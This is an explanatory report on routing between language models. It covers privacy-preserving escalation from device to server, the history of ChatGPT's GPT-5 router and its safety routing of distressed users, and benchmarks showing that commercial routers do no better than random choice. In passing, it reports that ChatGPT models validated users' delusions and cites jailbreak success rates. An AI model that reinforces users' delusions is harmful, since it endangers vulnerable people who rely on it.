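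*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) uses a language model to automate this kind of estimate, then uses the estimate to refine PAPILLON's instructions. The team rewarded good replies and large estimated groups, but did not reward reducing leaks of names and other direct identifiers. With Llama-3.1 (8 billion), quality rose from 74.7% to 82.8%, but leakage also rose, from 24.9% to 35.8%. The estimate hardly changed, so it could not replace counting leaked details. The estimate also relies on population statistics recalled by the model, which the team did not check against real ones.

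The task itself may be private too. A health authority that asks how to share scarce supplies among hospitals reveals a shortage even if it removes every name and number. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a cloud model could identify the purpose of such requests 93 to 99% of the time after the sensitive values were removed. The paper's system disguises the whole problem as another with the same mathematical structure. The hospitals become computing jobs, the supplies become processors, and the local model translates the solution back. This cut correct guesses to almost zero on 100 tasks. Carol's question can't be disguised this way, because a diagnosis depends on the medical meaning of the symptoms.

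### Weighing privacy in the decision to escalate

A confidence score doesn't measure how much private information an escalation would reveal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, trained a cascade to base its decisions on both. After the local model answers, a separate program keeps the answer, escalates the request, or masks private words and then escalates. On summaries of patients' health questions, the cascade exposed 24% of private tokens, compared with 70 to 98% for the alternatives. It also sent fewer requests to the server and scored slightly higher. The masking relies on a stored list of private words and can miss new ones. The server model had only 7 billion parameters and the local one 2 billion, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much accuracy could be lost when the remote model is far stronger.

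Hui and colleagues make the exchange rate explicit. Their router sends each sentence of a message to the local or the remote model, and training rewards it by this formula:

reward = 1 if the reply is good enough, otherwise 0, − λ × (share of private details revealed)²

At the default λ of 5, the penalty for revealing a fifth of the details is 0.2, so doing so is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good reply by more than 20 percentage points. The penalty for revealing half is 1.25, which is more than the reward for a good reply. On medical messages like Carol's, with a 7-billion-parameter local model, the default setting gave good replies 88.4% of the time and revealed 12.0% of the private details. Raising λ to 20 reduced leakage to 1.2% and good replies to 79.2%. The local model alone gave good replies 60.1% of the time.

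The conflict is sharper than it needs to be because the router works in whole sentences. Carol's negative flu test is in the same sentence as the name of the clinic, so the router must reveal or withhold both, whereas a rewriter could separate them.

A ban on sending anything private avoids these trade-offs but leads to more missed escalations. In Huang and colleagues' medical test, keeping every question on the device lowered accuracy by 19 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 45 with the 1.5-billion one, compared with sending the full text to GPT-4o. The loss is greatest for people whose devices can run only the smallest models. A less rigid system could show users the rewritten question and let them decide whether to send it. Carol's family might be willing to reveal her age and symptoms for a better answer, and they could spot a detail that the rewriter had dropped or made up.

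## ChatGPT: choosing a model for each message

Every model behind ChatGPT runs in a data centre, so its router never decides whether text leaves the user's device, and a low battery doesn't affect its choice. As on a phone, though, the router has to predict from each message which model is needed, and the user bears the consequences of a wrong prediction. OpenAI released such a router to a mass audience in August 2025 and withdrew or replaced most of it over the following year.

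### How the GPT-5 router worked

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, which takes more time and computation. OpenAI called the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking, and the fast model became known as GPT-5 Instant. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools such as web search, and what the user explicitly asked for. Users could get the reasoning model by typing "think hard about this", and paying users could also select it from a menu.

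OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals miss errors that users don't notice. Measuring correctness could reveal those errors, but only on questions whose answers OpenAI can verify. The announcement doesn't explain how the company measured it.

The model also depended on usage, because a "mini" version of each model took over once users reached their limit. Someone asking many questions about a frightening diagnosis could therefore start with the full model and finish with a smaller one, perhaps just as the questions became more specific. Apple's later design for Siri AI instead pauses advanced requests when users reach their limit.

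### The launch

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on the day the model came out, 7 August 2025. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the "malfunctioning switcher" among that day's faults. A broken router is hard for users to recognise. If it sends hard questions to the fast model, they get worse answers but no error message, and may well conclude that the new model is poor.

Some of the disappointment was probably unrelated to routing. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, who thought the main problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, suspected but could not confirm that the system sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their answers, which allowed contradictions.

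The complaints about control were easier to trace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the company removed most of it overnight. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and that existing chats with GPT-4o, the previous default, would open in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Some users had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Others suspected that OpenAI was trying to deceive them. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back, as Willison also recorded, and within days the company restored it, but only for paying users. It also raised usage limits and said that it had fixed the routing.

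### How much depended on the choice

OpenAI's launch figures for factual errors compare each GPT-5 model with a different predecessor. On typical ChatGPT prompts with web search on, the fast model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The reasoning model's were about 80% less likely to than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. If GPT-4o and o3 made errors equally often, the fast model's error rate was about 2.75 times the reasoning model's (0.55 / 0.20). The two GPT-5 models would have the same error rate only if o3 made errors about 2.75 times as often as GPT-4o.

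OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports safety scores for both GPT-5 models on the same tests. A system card is the document of test results that OpenAI publishes with a model. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules. The fast model appears twice because OpenAI updated it on 3 October 2025.

| Test | Fast model, August | Fast model, October | Reasoning model |
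|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 70.0% | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Violent crime | 78.3% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| Extremism | 92.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 85.8% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 46.6% |

In August the fast model broke the rules on violent crime almost five times as often as the reasoning model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, succeeded about twelve times as often against the fast model. The router's estimate of a message's difficulty therefore also determined how well protected the conversation was, though nobody intended this. The effect would matter most if a router tended to keep harmful requests with the weaker model.

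OpenAI built these tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. If most of those conversations came from the default model, the tests also exaggerate its weakness. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complains of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. The same model's score can also differ between publications. On emotional reliance, the test for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, the August fast model scores 68.8% in the November document but 50.7% in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the gaps on mental health are much too large to dismiss.

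### Moving distressed users to another model

In late September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that, when a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional subject, could switch ChatGPT to a model meant to handle it more carefully. In *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, Bellan (2025) connects the change to incidents in which ChatGPT models validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

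Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router judged each message separately and that any switch was temporary. He compared the system to the existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model, and said it aimed to give answers that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

Neither the statement nor the October addendum gives the share of distressed messages that the router caught, or the share of ordinary ones that it moved by mistake. The mental-health scores do set a rough limit on what it could achieve. That test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. If the router caught a share *d* of such conversations and sent them to the reasoning model, the share of acceptable responses would be:

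25.1% + *d* × (46.6% − 25.1%)

At *d* = 0.8 this comes to 42.3%. With a perfect detector it would be 46.6%, so more than half of the responses to these hard cases would still be unacceptable. The real system may have done better. Turley described the destination as "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care", and such a model could score higher than the one in the table.

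Retraining the fast model achieved far more. OpenAI worked with over 170 mental-health experts on the 3 October update, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80%. The fast model's score on the mental-health test rose from 25.1% to 94.4%, without needing a router to detect anything. The update may have made the model slightly worse at answering factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

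The update also made the old routing wrong. BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reports that ChatGPT would now send messages showing distress to Instant. OpenAI said Instant performed "just as well" as Thinking on these messages, but by the November figures it did about twice as well. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, had told Goldman that an advantage of a system of several models is that a company can upgrade one part at a time. But each upgrade can change which model is safest for a given message, and a router that nobody adjusts will keep sending people to the model that used to be better.

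In November, GPT-5.1 Instant again scored higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, with 88.3% against 68.4% on mental health and 94.5% against 78.5% on emotional reliance. An early trial on live traffic suggested that both models handled mental-health conversations slightly better than their predecessors, although Instant had scored lower than its predecessor on the mental-health test. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the trial's result, because bad responses are rare and the trial was small. OpenAI's addendum mentions routing to "specific safer models" as a further option if live monitoring showed a need.

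### Consent and disclosure

People who used GPT-4o in September 2025 had chosen it and were paying for it, because OpenAI had restored it only on paid plans. Many reacted strongly when a different model began to answer some of their messages. BleepingComputer found that ChatGPT could pass a request to a reasoning model even when the user had selected Instant.

There is a reasonable case for overriding the user's choice here. Someone whose delusions a model has been encouraging is badly placed to decide whether it should continue, and asking permission would let the harmful conversation continue in the cases that prompted the change. But the router also moves people who are in no danger, and they may outnumber those who are. Suppose one message in a thousand shows acute distress, and the router catches 90% of those and wrongly moves 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would move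 900 from people in distress and 9,990 from everyone else, so about 92% of the switches would affect people who didn't need them. For example, someone writing about a death in the family might find that the conversation's tone had changed.

The argument for switching models without users' consent gives less support to switching without telling them. OpenAI said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That helps only users who already suspect a switch, and it may not help even them, because the router chooses a model for each message separately. The question "Which model are you?" is unemotional, so the default model might answer it. Turley's statement doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT would then name the model that wrote the earlier reply.

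A label on every response, like the one Google's hybrid system gives to app developers, would remove that doubt. But a distressed person might read a notice of the switch as a judgement on them. A discreet label that users could open would avoid most of that problem.

### From routing by message to routing by plan

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to the reasoning model if they were on the free plan or Go, its cheapest paid plan. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the change affected hundreds of millions of users.

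Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the rollback to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. The router had also raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. If they went back to choosing reasoning as rarely as before, more than six-sevenths of that use disappeared. Some of it was surely unnecessary, but the rollback left the decision to escalate with users, who often can't tell that a question is hard. OpenAI partly offset this by improving the fast model's safety and reasoning.

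Paying users kept the router for longer. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) had reported the month before. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any removal of GPT-4o, but its users got six weeks at most.

In August 2026 a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took over both quick and longer answers on the Plus and Pro plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI had announced this goal at the launch of GPT-5. Those subscribers set the model's effort level with a slider. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats. They also got a Think button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. The default model now depended on the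 user's plan rather than the message. This is cruder than a router but easier to understand, because users can tell from their plan which model is answering.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows how much the plans differed. The safety figures are again shares of acceptable responses, with both models at their lowest reasoning setting. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, and its Professional version covers questions from clinicians.

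| Test, August 2026 | Luna (free and Go) | Sol (Plus and Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Violent crime | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| HealthBench, score out of 100 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Professional, score out of 100 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
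| Factual errors on ordinary factual prompts, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | about 30% fewer | about 60% fewer |
| Factual errors on medical, legal and financial prompts, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | over 60% fewer | about 60% fewer |

OpenAI has changed its tests too much for these percentages to be comparable with those of 2025, but the gaps between models are informative. The smaller model, Luna, is now practically level with the larger one, Sol, on safety but behind on knowledge. Measured against the same predecessor, Luna makes 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 times as many factual errors as Sol on ordinary factual prompts, and it trails by ten points on clinicians' questions. On medical, legal and financial prompts, they make errors about equally often. That is encouraging for free users, though an answer can be free of errors and still omit something a doctor would want in it.

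In the simulated conversations about self-harm, both models scored lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 96.7%. The drop was statistically significant for Sol. The tests used the lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses among real users and planned to keep monitoring. The card's account of these tests mentions no second model to take over a sensitive conversation. By this point, OpenAI seems to have relied mainly on making the default model safe enough to handle such conversations itself. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported that GPT-6 began to reach every plan in October.

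Escalation remains in ChatGPT's voice mode. Since September 2026, the voice model has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*. Users choose the stronger model and its level of effort in advance, but the system still has to detect when a spoken question needs it. In the same update, OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini voice model when they reached their limit. Go subscribers lost the full voice model and now get the mini version from the start.

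## Six commercial routers tested against random choice

Several commercial routers are sold as separate products, unlike the router inside ChatGPT, so researchers can send them identical questions and grade the results. Their vendors promise to cut costs with little loss of quality. Picking a model at random also cuts costs, so a router is worth having only if it does better than random choice. The models behind these routers run on servers, so the tests measure how well a router chooses a model for each request, not how well a phone-sized model answers it.

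### Two early routers

Ding and colleagues' Hybrid LLM router predicts whether a small model's answer will be at least as good as a large one's. It saved the most when the two models were similar. With the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, it sent 40% of requests to the smaller model with no loss of average quality.

The router did much worse when it chose between an 800-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one, a pair more like what a phone and a server would run. On almost 90% of requests, none of the small model's sampled answers matched the large model's, so the router had little to learn from and did only slightly better than random choice. Ding and colleagues then trained it to predict whether the small model would come within a set margin of the large one. Giving 40% of requests to the small model then lowered average quality by 10.3%, compared with 13.8%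 for the basic version.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The routers predict the probability that the stronger model would win the vote, and send it the request if that probability is above a threshold. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, the best routers cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench (a set of open-ended questions), 1.41 on MMLU and 1.49 on GSM8K.

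Those factors compare each router with random choice at the same quality. To reach 95% of GPT-4's score on MT Bench, random choice had to send 49.0% of questions to GPT-4 and the best router 13.4%, a factor of 3.66. Reaching 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because it was only halfway between the two models' scores, so Mixtral alone must have reached about 89% of GPT-4's score.

The savings also depended on how closely the questions resembled the training data. Routers trained only on the votes did about as well as random choice on MMLU and GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, under 2% of the training data, was enough for routers to beat random choice on MMLU. A router trained on general chat may therefore do little better than random choice at a hospital or law firm until the organization adds its own examples.

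### The test

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested routers from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond, vLLM, Nadir and Orca on 25 and 26 August 2026. Several can be set to favour lower cost or higher quality, so the test covered 14 settings. The 800 questions were split equally among eight categories: coding, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, factual questions, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The paper reports 17 source benchmarks but lists 18.

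For each question, the team recorded which model the router picked, then sent the question to that model directly and graded the answer, so that prices and grading were the same for every router. The team also ran 26 models on all the questions and defined a question's difficulty as the share of those models that failed it.

The baseline picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, the most accurate of the 26. Flash cost 96% less than Opus and scored only 1.6 percentage points lower. The team adjusted the mix until its average cost matched that of the router being tested. For example, Azure's "balanced" setting cost $15.69 per thousand questions and got 72.8% right, while a random mix at that price got 81.2%.

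The last two columns of the table run from −1 to +1. One shows how strongly a router tended to choose more capable models for harder questions, and the other shows how strongly it tended to choose more expensive models for questions with longer answers.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Points above or below random choice | Link with difficulty | Link with answer length |
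|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
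| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 | +0.18 | −0.19 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 | +0.12 | +0.71 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 | +0.12 | +0.63 |
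| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

No setting beat random choice, and 13 of the 14 did worse by more than the margin of error. The exception was vLLM's router, which had an advantage because the team had set it up with their own training questions, sorted into the same eight categories as the test.

The baseline also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues picked its two models knowing how all 26 performed. One of the two, Flash, had come out only 12 days before the test, and some routers didn't yet offer it. For those routers, they made a second comparison with a random mix of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July. In this fairer comparison, five settings matched random choice within the margin of error, nine still did worse, and none clearly did better.

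### What the routers responded to

The link with difficulty is measured on pairs of questions that differ in difficulty and went to models of different ability. It is the share of these pairs in which the harder question got the more capable model, minus the share in which it got the less capable one. Azure's quality setting had the highest figure, +0.18, so the harder question got the more capable model in 59% of pairs. For OpenRouter's auto router at "high", the share was 42%, below the 50% expected from random choice.

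Microsoft's documentation says that the Azure router analyses each prompt to determine "how challenging it is". It may well do so, but the estimate had little influence on the choice of model. OpenRouter's router doesn't estimate difficulty. It classifies each request by type and picks the models that OpenRouter's customers used most for that type in the past week.

Questions with longer answers tended to be harder, so a router that responded to difficulty would have spent more on them. Five settings clearly spent less. This is probably because model use is priced by the token, while a correct short answer counts as much towards accuracy as a correct long one. A router can therefore raise its score cheaply by using the strong model on questions with short answers.

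Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking", and demonstrated it by pairing Opus with a cheap model, gpt-oss-20b, which is much weaker than Flash. They let Opus answer one fifth of the questions. When Opus was given the questions with the shortest answers, the pair scored 59.5% at $1.03 per thousand questions. Giving Opus the hardest fifth instead added 1.6 points and cost roughly 67 times as much. A router that exploits this would tend to send a request for a long comparison of two treatments to the weak model, and a question about a date to the strong one.

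Most of the routers also chose models largely by subject, sending nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model. Within a benchmark, hardly any router setting measurably sent harder questions to better models. Routing by subject wastes money on easy sums if most of the mathematics questions in the router's training data were hard, and it sends a hard question to a weak model if questions in that subject are usually easy. Orca was an exception, spreading each benchmark's questions over dozens of models, but it scored worst of all.

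Academic routers are similarly limited. According to *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best ones did about as well as giving each dataset to the model with the best record on it.

### How many models a router needs

Orca used 96 models in the test, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that was years out of date. Nadir, by contrast, offered only Claude models, and the cheaper ones, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, gave less accuracy for their price than other companies' models.

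Wang and colleagues found that, at every budget, the best pair of models came within one point of the best set of any size, even with a hypothetical router that knew every question's true difficulty. They were testing the argument that a large set helps because mid-priced models suit questions of medium difficulty.

Another argument is that models have different specialities. The team first described each model by a single ability score and each question by a single difficulty score. Adding as many as eight traits to capture specialities improved predictions only slightly. Specialities did matter in an older collection of models, where routing by subject beat routing by difficulty.

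They may still matter in programming. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 7,080 coding tasks and found that the best model varied with the type of task. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the router on 2,919 other tasks.

| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the task alone | 41.4% |
| Best model for each type of task, from past results | 47.5% |
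| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same past results | 47.7% |
| Oracle that knows the best model for each task | 57.0% |

Giving Sonnet past results raised its score by more than six points, but a simple lookup table did almost as well without using a language model to choose. Zhou and colleagues conclude that routers lack information, not reasoning ability. Their own router runs the code the chosen model writes, records whether it works, and looks up the ten most similar past tasks before choosing again. This works for code because a computer can test it, but few people who ask about a rash or a rental contract report whether the answer was right.

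The oracle's lead probably exaggerates what a router could gain. Models give different answers on different attempts, so when eight try the same task, one may succeed by luck. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison, in which no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data, even when cost didn't count.

The best evidence in favour of routers comes from *LLMRouterBench*. The top methods improved average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model in that test, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Hybrid LLM could not save money without losing accuracy, and OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5. The method that best balanced cost and accuracy sorts similar questions into groups and sends each group to a model that did well on it before. *LLMRouterBench* drew its training and test questions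 from the same datasets, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of requests.

*RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that commercial ones tended to be more accurate but much more expensive, and that routers in general used cheap models too little. Wang and colleagues' results fit the last finding, because using Flash alone would have beaten most of the settings they tested.

### Why the usual objective neglects the hardest questions

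Researchers usually judge routers by accuracy for a given cost. Many routers pursue this directly by picking the model with the highest value of:

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

The number λ sets how much cost matters. The rule sounds sensible, but it gives a router little reason to escalate the questions that are hardest of all. Wang and colleagues explain why with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly:

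σ(θ − *d*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the strong model has ability θ₁ and the weak one θ₂, escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by:

gain = σ(θ₁ − *d*) − σ(θ₂ − *d*)

The values θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, chosen here for illustration, give these results:

| Difficulty *d* | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
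| 2 | 50% | 12% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The gain is largest halfway between the two abilities, at *d* = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 = 1. Beyond that point, the strong model's accuracy falls faster than the weak model's, which is already low. On very hard questions, each further unit of difficulty divides the gain by about 2.7. A router with a limited budget therefore escalates questions at *d* = 1 first. Escalating a question at *d* = 4 gains no more than escalating a very easy one at *d* = −2.

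The same pattern appeared with real questions. When Opus replaced gpt-oss-20b on one fifth of the questions, the score was 6.3 points higher if Opus got the second-hardest fifth rather than the hardest. The pattern held in two of the three outside datasets the team checked.

Azure's balanced setting could have the same effect. Microsoft says the router considers every model whose predicted quality is close to the best for that prompt, for example within 1 to 2%, and picks the cheapest. If those are percentage points, a question at *d* = 6 would go to the weak model, because the strong one improves the chance of a correct answer by only 1.6 points.

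All of this treats every error as equally harmful. The next step is an illustration that goes beyond Wang and colleagues' paper. Suppose that an error at *d* = 1 does one unit of harm and an error at *d* = 4 does *h* units. Escalating one question then prevents 0.46 units of harm on average at *d* = 1, and 0.10 × *h* at *d* = 4. The harder question should come first if:

*h* > 0.462 / 0.101 ≈ 4.6

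With 100 questions at each level, a budget for 100 escalations and *h* = 10, the choices compare as follows:

| Questions escalated | Errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 1,055 |
| The 100 at *d* = 1 | 125 | 1,009 |
| The 100 at *d* = 4 | 161 | 954 |

Escalating the moderately hard questions prevents far more errors but less harm, so a test that counts only errors would rank the more harmful router higher. The break-even harm ratio also depends on cost. If answers to the harder questions cost three times as much, the budget covers only a third as many, and an error on one must do about 14 times the harm of an error on a moderately hard question before the harder questions should be escalated first. At *d* = 6, the ratio is about 30 even when costs are equal.

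Escalation wouldn't help much at *d* = 4 anyway, because the strong model still gets 88 of the 100 questions wrong. A warning or a referral to a person who knows the subject could prevent more harm than either model's answer.

Wang and colleagues propose a different correction, which rewards a router for escalating hard questions whether or not the strong model succeeds. They class a question as hard if at least half of the 26 models fail it, which covers 26% of the test. They argue that users would want the better model used on these questions, but admit that this is a judgement and make the correction optional. Weighing by harm gives a firmer reason to escalate, and it doesn't reward spending money on questions that neither model can answer.

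The other two corrections are easier to accept. Charging a fixed average price for each model's answers removes the reward for escalating questions with short answers. Measuring how well a router ranks questions by difficulty within each benchmark prevents it from scoring well just by recognising the subject.

### A better router with nothing to gain

Wang and colleagues also built their own router to choose between Flash and Opus. It estimates a question's difficulty from the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, as that model reads the question. It sent harder questions to Opus more consistently than any commercial router did, but on categories missing from its training, it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below random choice at the three budgets tested. Even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty would have scored between 0.2 points below random choice and 0.2 above, because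 Flash and Opus perform almost equally well.

Difficulty was hard to predict for categories of question missing from the training data. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the correlation between predicted and true difficulty was 0.59 when the training data covered the test's categories and 0.12 when it didn't. For new categories, ten times as much training data did not improve the ranking of questions by difficulty within a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that difficulty can be predicted only to a limited extent from the question alone. If they are right, cascades have an advantage because they can also examine the small model's answer.

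The conclusion that better routing would gain little doesn't apply to a phone and a server, where the models differ much more in ability. With gpt-oss-20b in place of Flash, a random mix costing $10 per thousand questions scored 57.4% instead of 81.2%, so a good router would have far more to gain. Routing by difficulty alone still worked poorly. At $40 per thousand questions, sending the hardest ones to Opus scored 6.4 points below random choice, because the answers to those questions were long and expensive, and Opus often got them wrong too.

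The test has other limits. The researchers work for an AI company, Fastino Labs, though they probably weren't trying to promote its router, since they report that it gains nothing. They collected only one answer per model to each question, all in English, and benchmark questions may differ from what people ask in practice. The routers also received each question without the descriptions of available tools that a real application would include.

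The test also used only standalone questions, so it didn't measure the cost of changing models during a conversation. Microsoft's November 2026 announcement, *Model router in Foundry Models*, describes an optional feature that takes this cost into account and may keep a conversation on its current model. It also says that Azure's router now chooses from more than 40 models, up from 21 in the August test. The August scores may therefore no longer apply to it, but they don't support giving a router more models to choose from. Customers can restrict the router to a subset, and two well-chosen models would be a reasonable place to start.

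## Where routing errors collect: hard questions, medicine and languages

The six commercial routers did no better than random choice on average, but an average doesn't show which questions a router gets wrong or who asked them. Where errors collect depends partly on how they are counted. Absolute errors are all the wrong answers that users receive. Errors against the large model are wrong answers where the large model would have been right, which in a two-tier system are the missed escalations. Errors against an oracle are wrong answers where at least one available model would have been right. A router can make many errors against an oracle and still be as accurate as the large model. It can also make no errors against an oracle while most of its users get wrong answers, if no available model can answer their questions.

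### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Each benchmark holds thousands of questions and the recorded results of 9 to 112 models, most of them too large for a phone. When cost didn't count, the five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the simplest came second overall. It picks the model that did best on the training questions most similar to the new one. Yet the best method on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, a pattern Lu and colleagues call the routing plateau.

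To check how much of the oracle's lead was luck, the team had nine models answer each of 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, but about 93% of its lead remained, so luck explains little of it.

These 5,000 questions come from Nine-by-30k, a benchmark the team built. The best router gets about 316 of every 1,000 wrong. Better routing couldn't help with 173 of those, because no model answers them correctly. The other 143 are errors the oracle would avoid, and about 93 of them fall on just 140 hard questions out of the 1,000.

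Lu and colleagues call a question hard if the number of models that answer it correctly is at most three or 30% of the total, whichever is larger. With 112 models, the limit is 33. Their figures imply that they leave out questions that no model gets right.

| Benchmark | Models | Hard questions | Wrong model chosen on hard questions | Wrong model chosen on easy questions | Share of the gap due to hard questions |
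|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 8.5% | 65.5% | 5.4% | 53.3% |
| RouterBench | 11 | 13.2% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 14.0% | 66.4% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 16.0% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 43.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 80.7% |

Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because when few models can answer a question, any method of choosing is more likely to pick one that fails. But a good router would do much better than chance. On Nine-by-30k, the routers failed on 66.4% of the hard questions, hardly better than a random pick among the nine models, which would fail on at least two thirds.

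The gap also varies by subject. On Nine-by-30k, the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle on reading comprehension and question answering, 10.5 on knowledge, common sense and safety, and 6.5 on mathematics.

### Why routers favour the model that is best on average

The routers chose models in almost the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions, and they chose the model with the best overall record far more often than any other. The correct answers to hard questions were spread much more evenly among the models.

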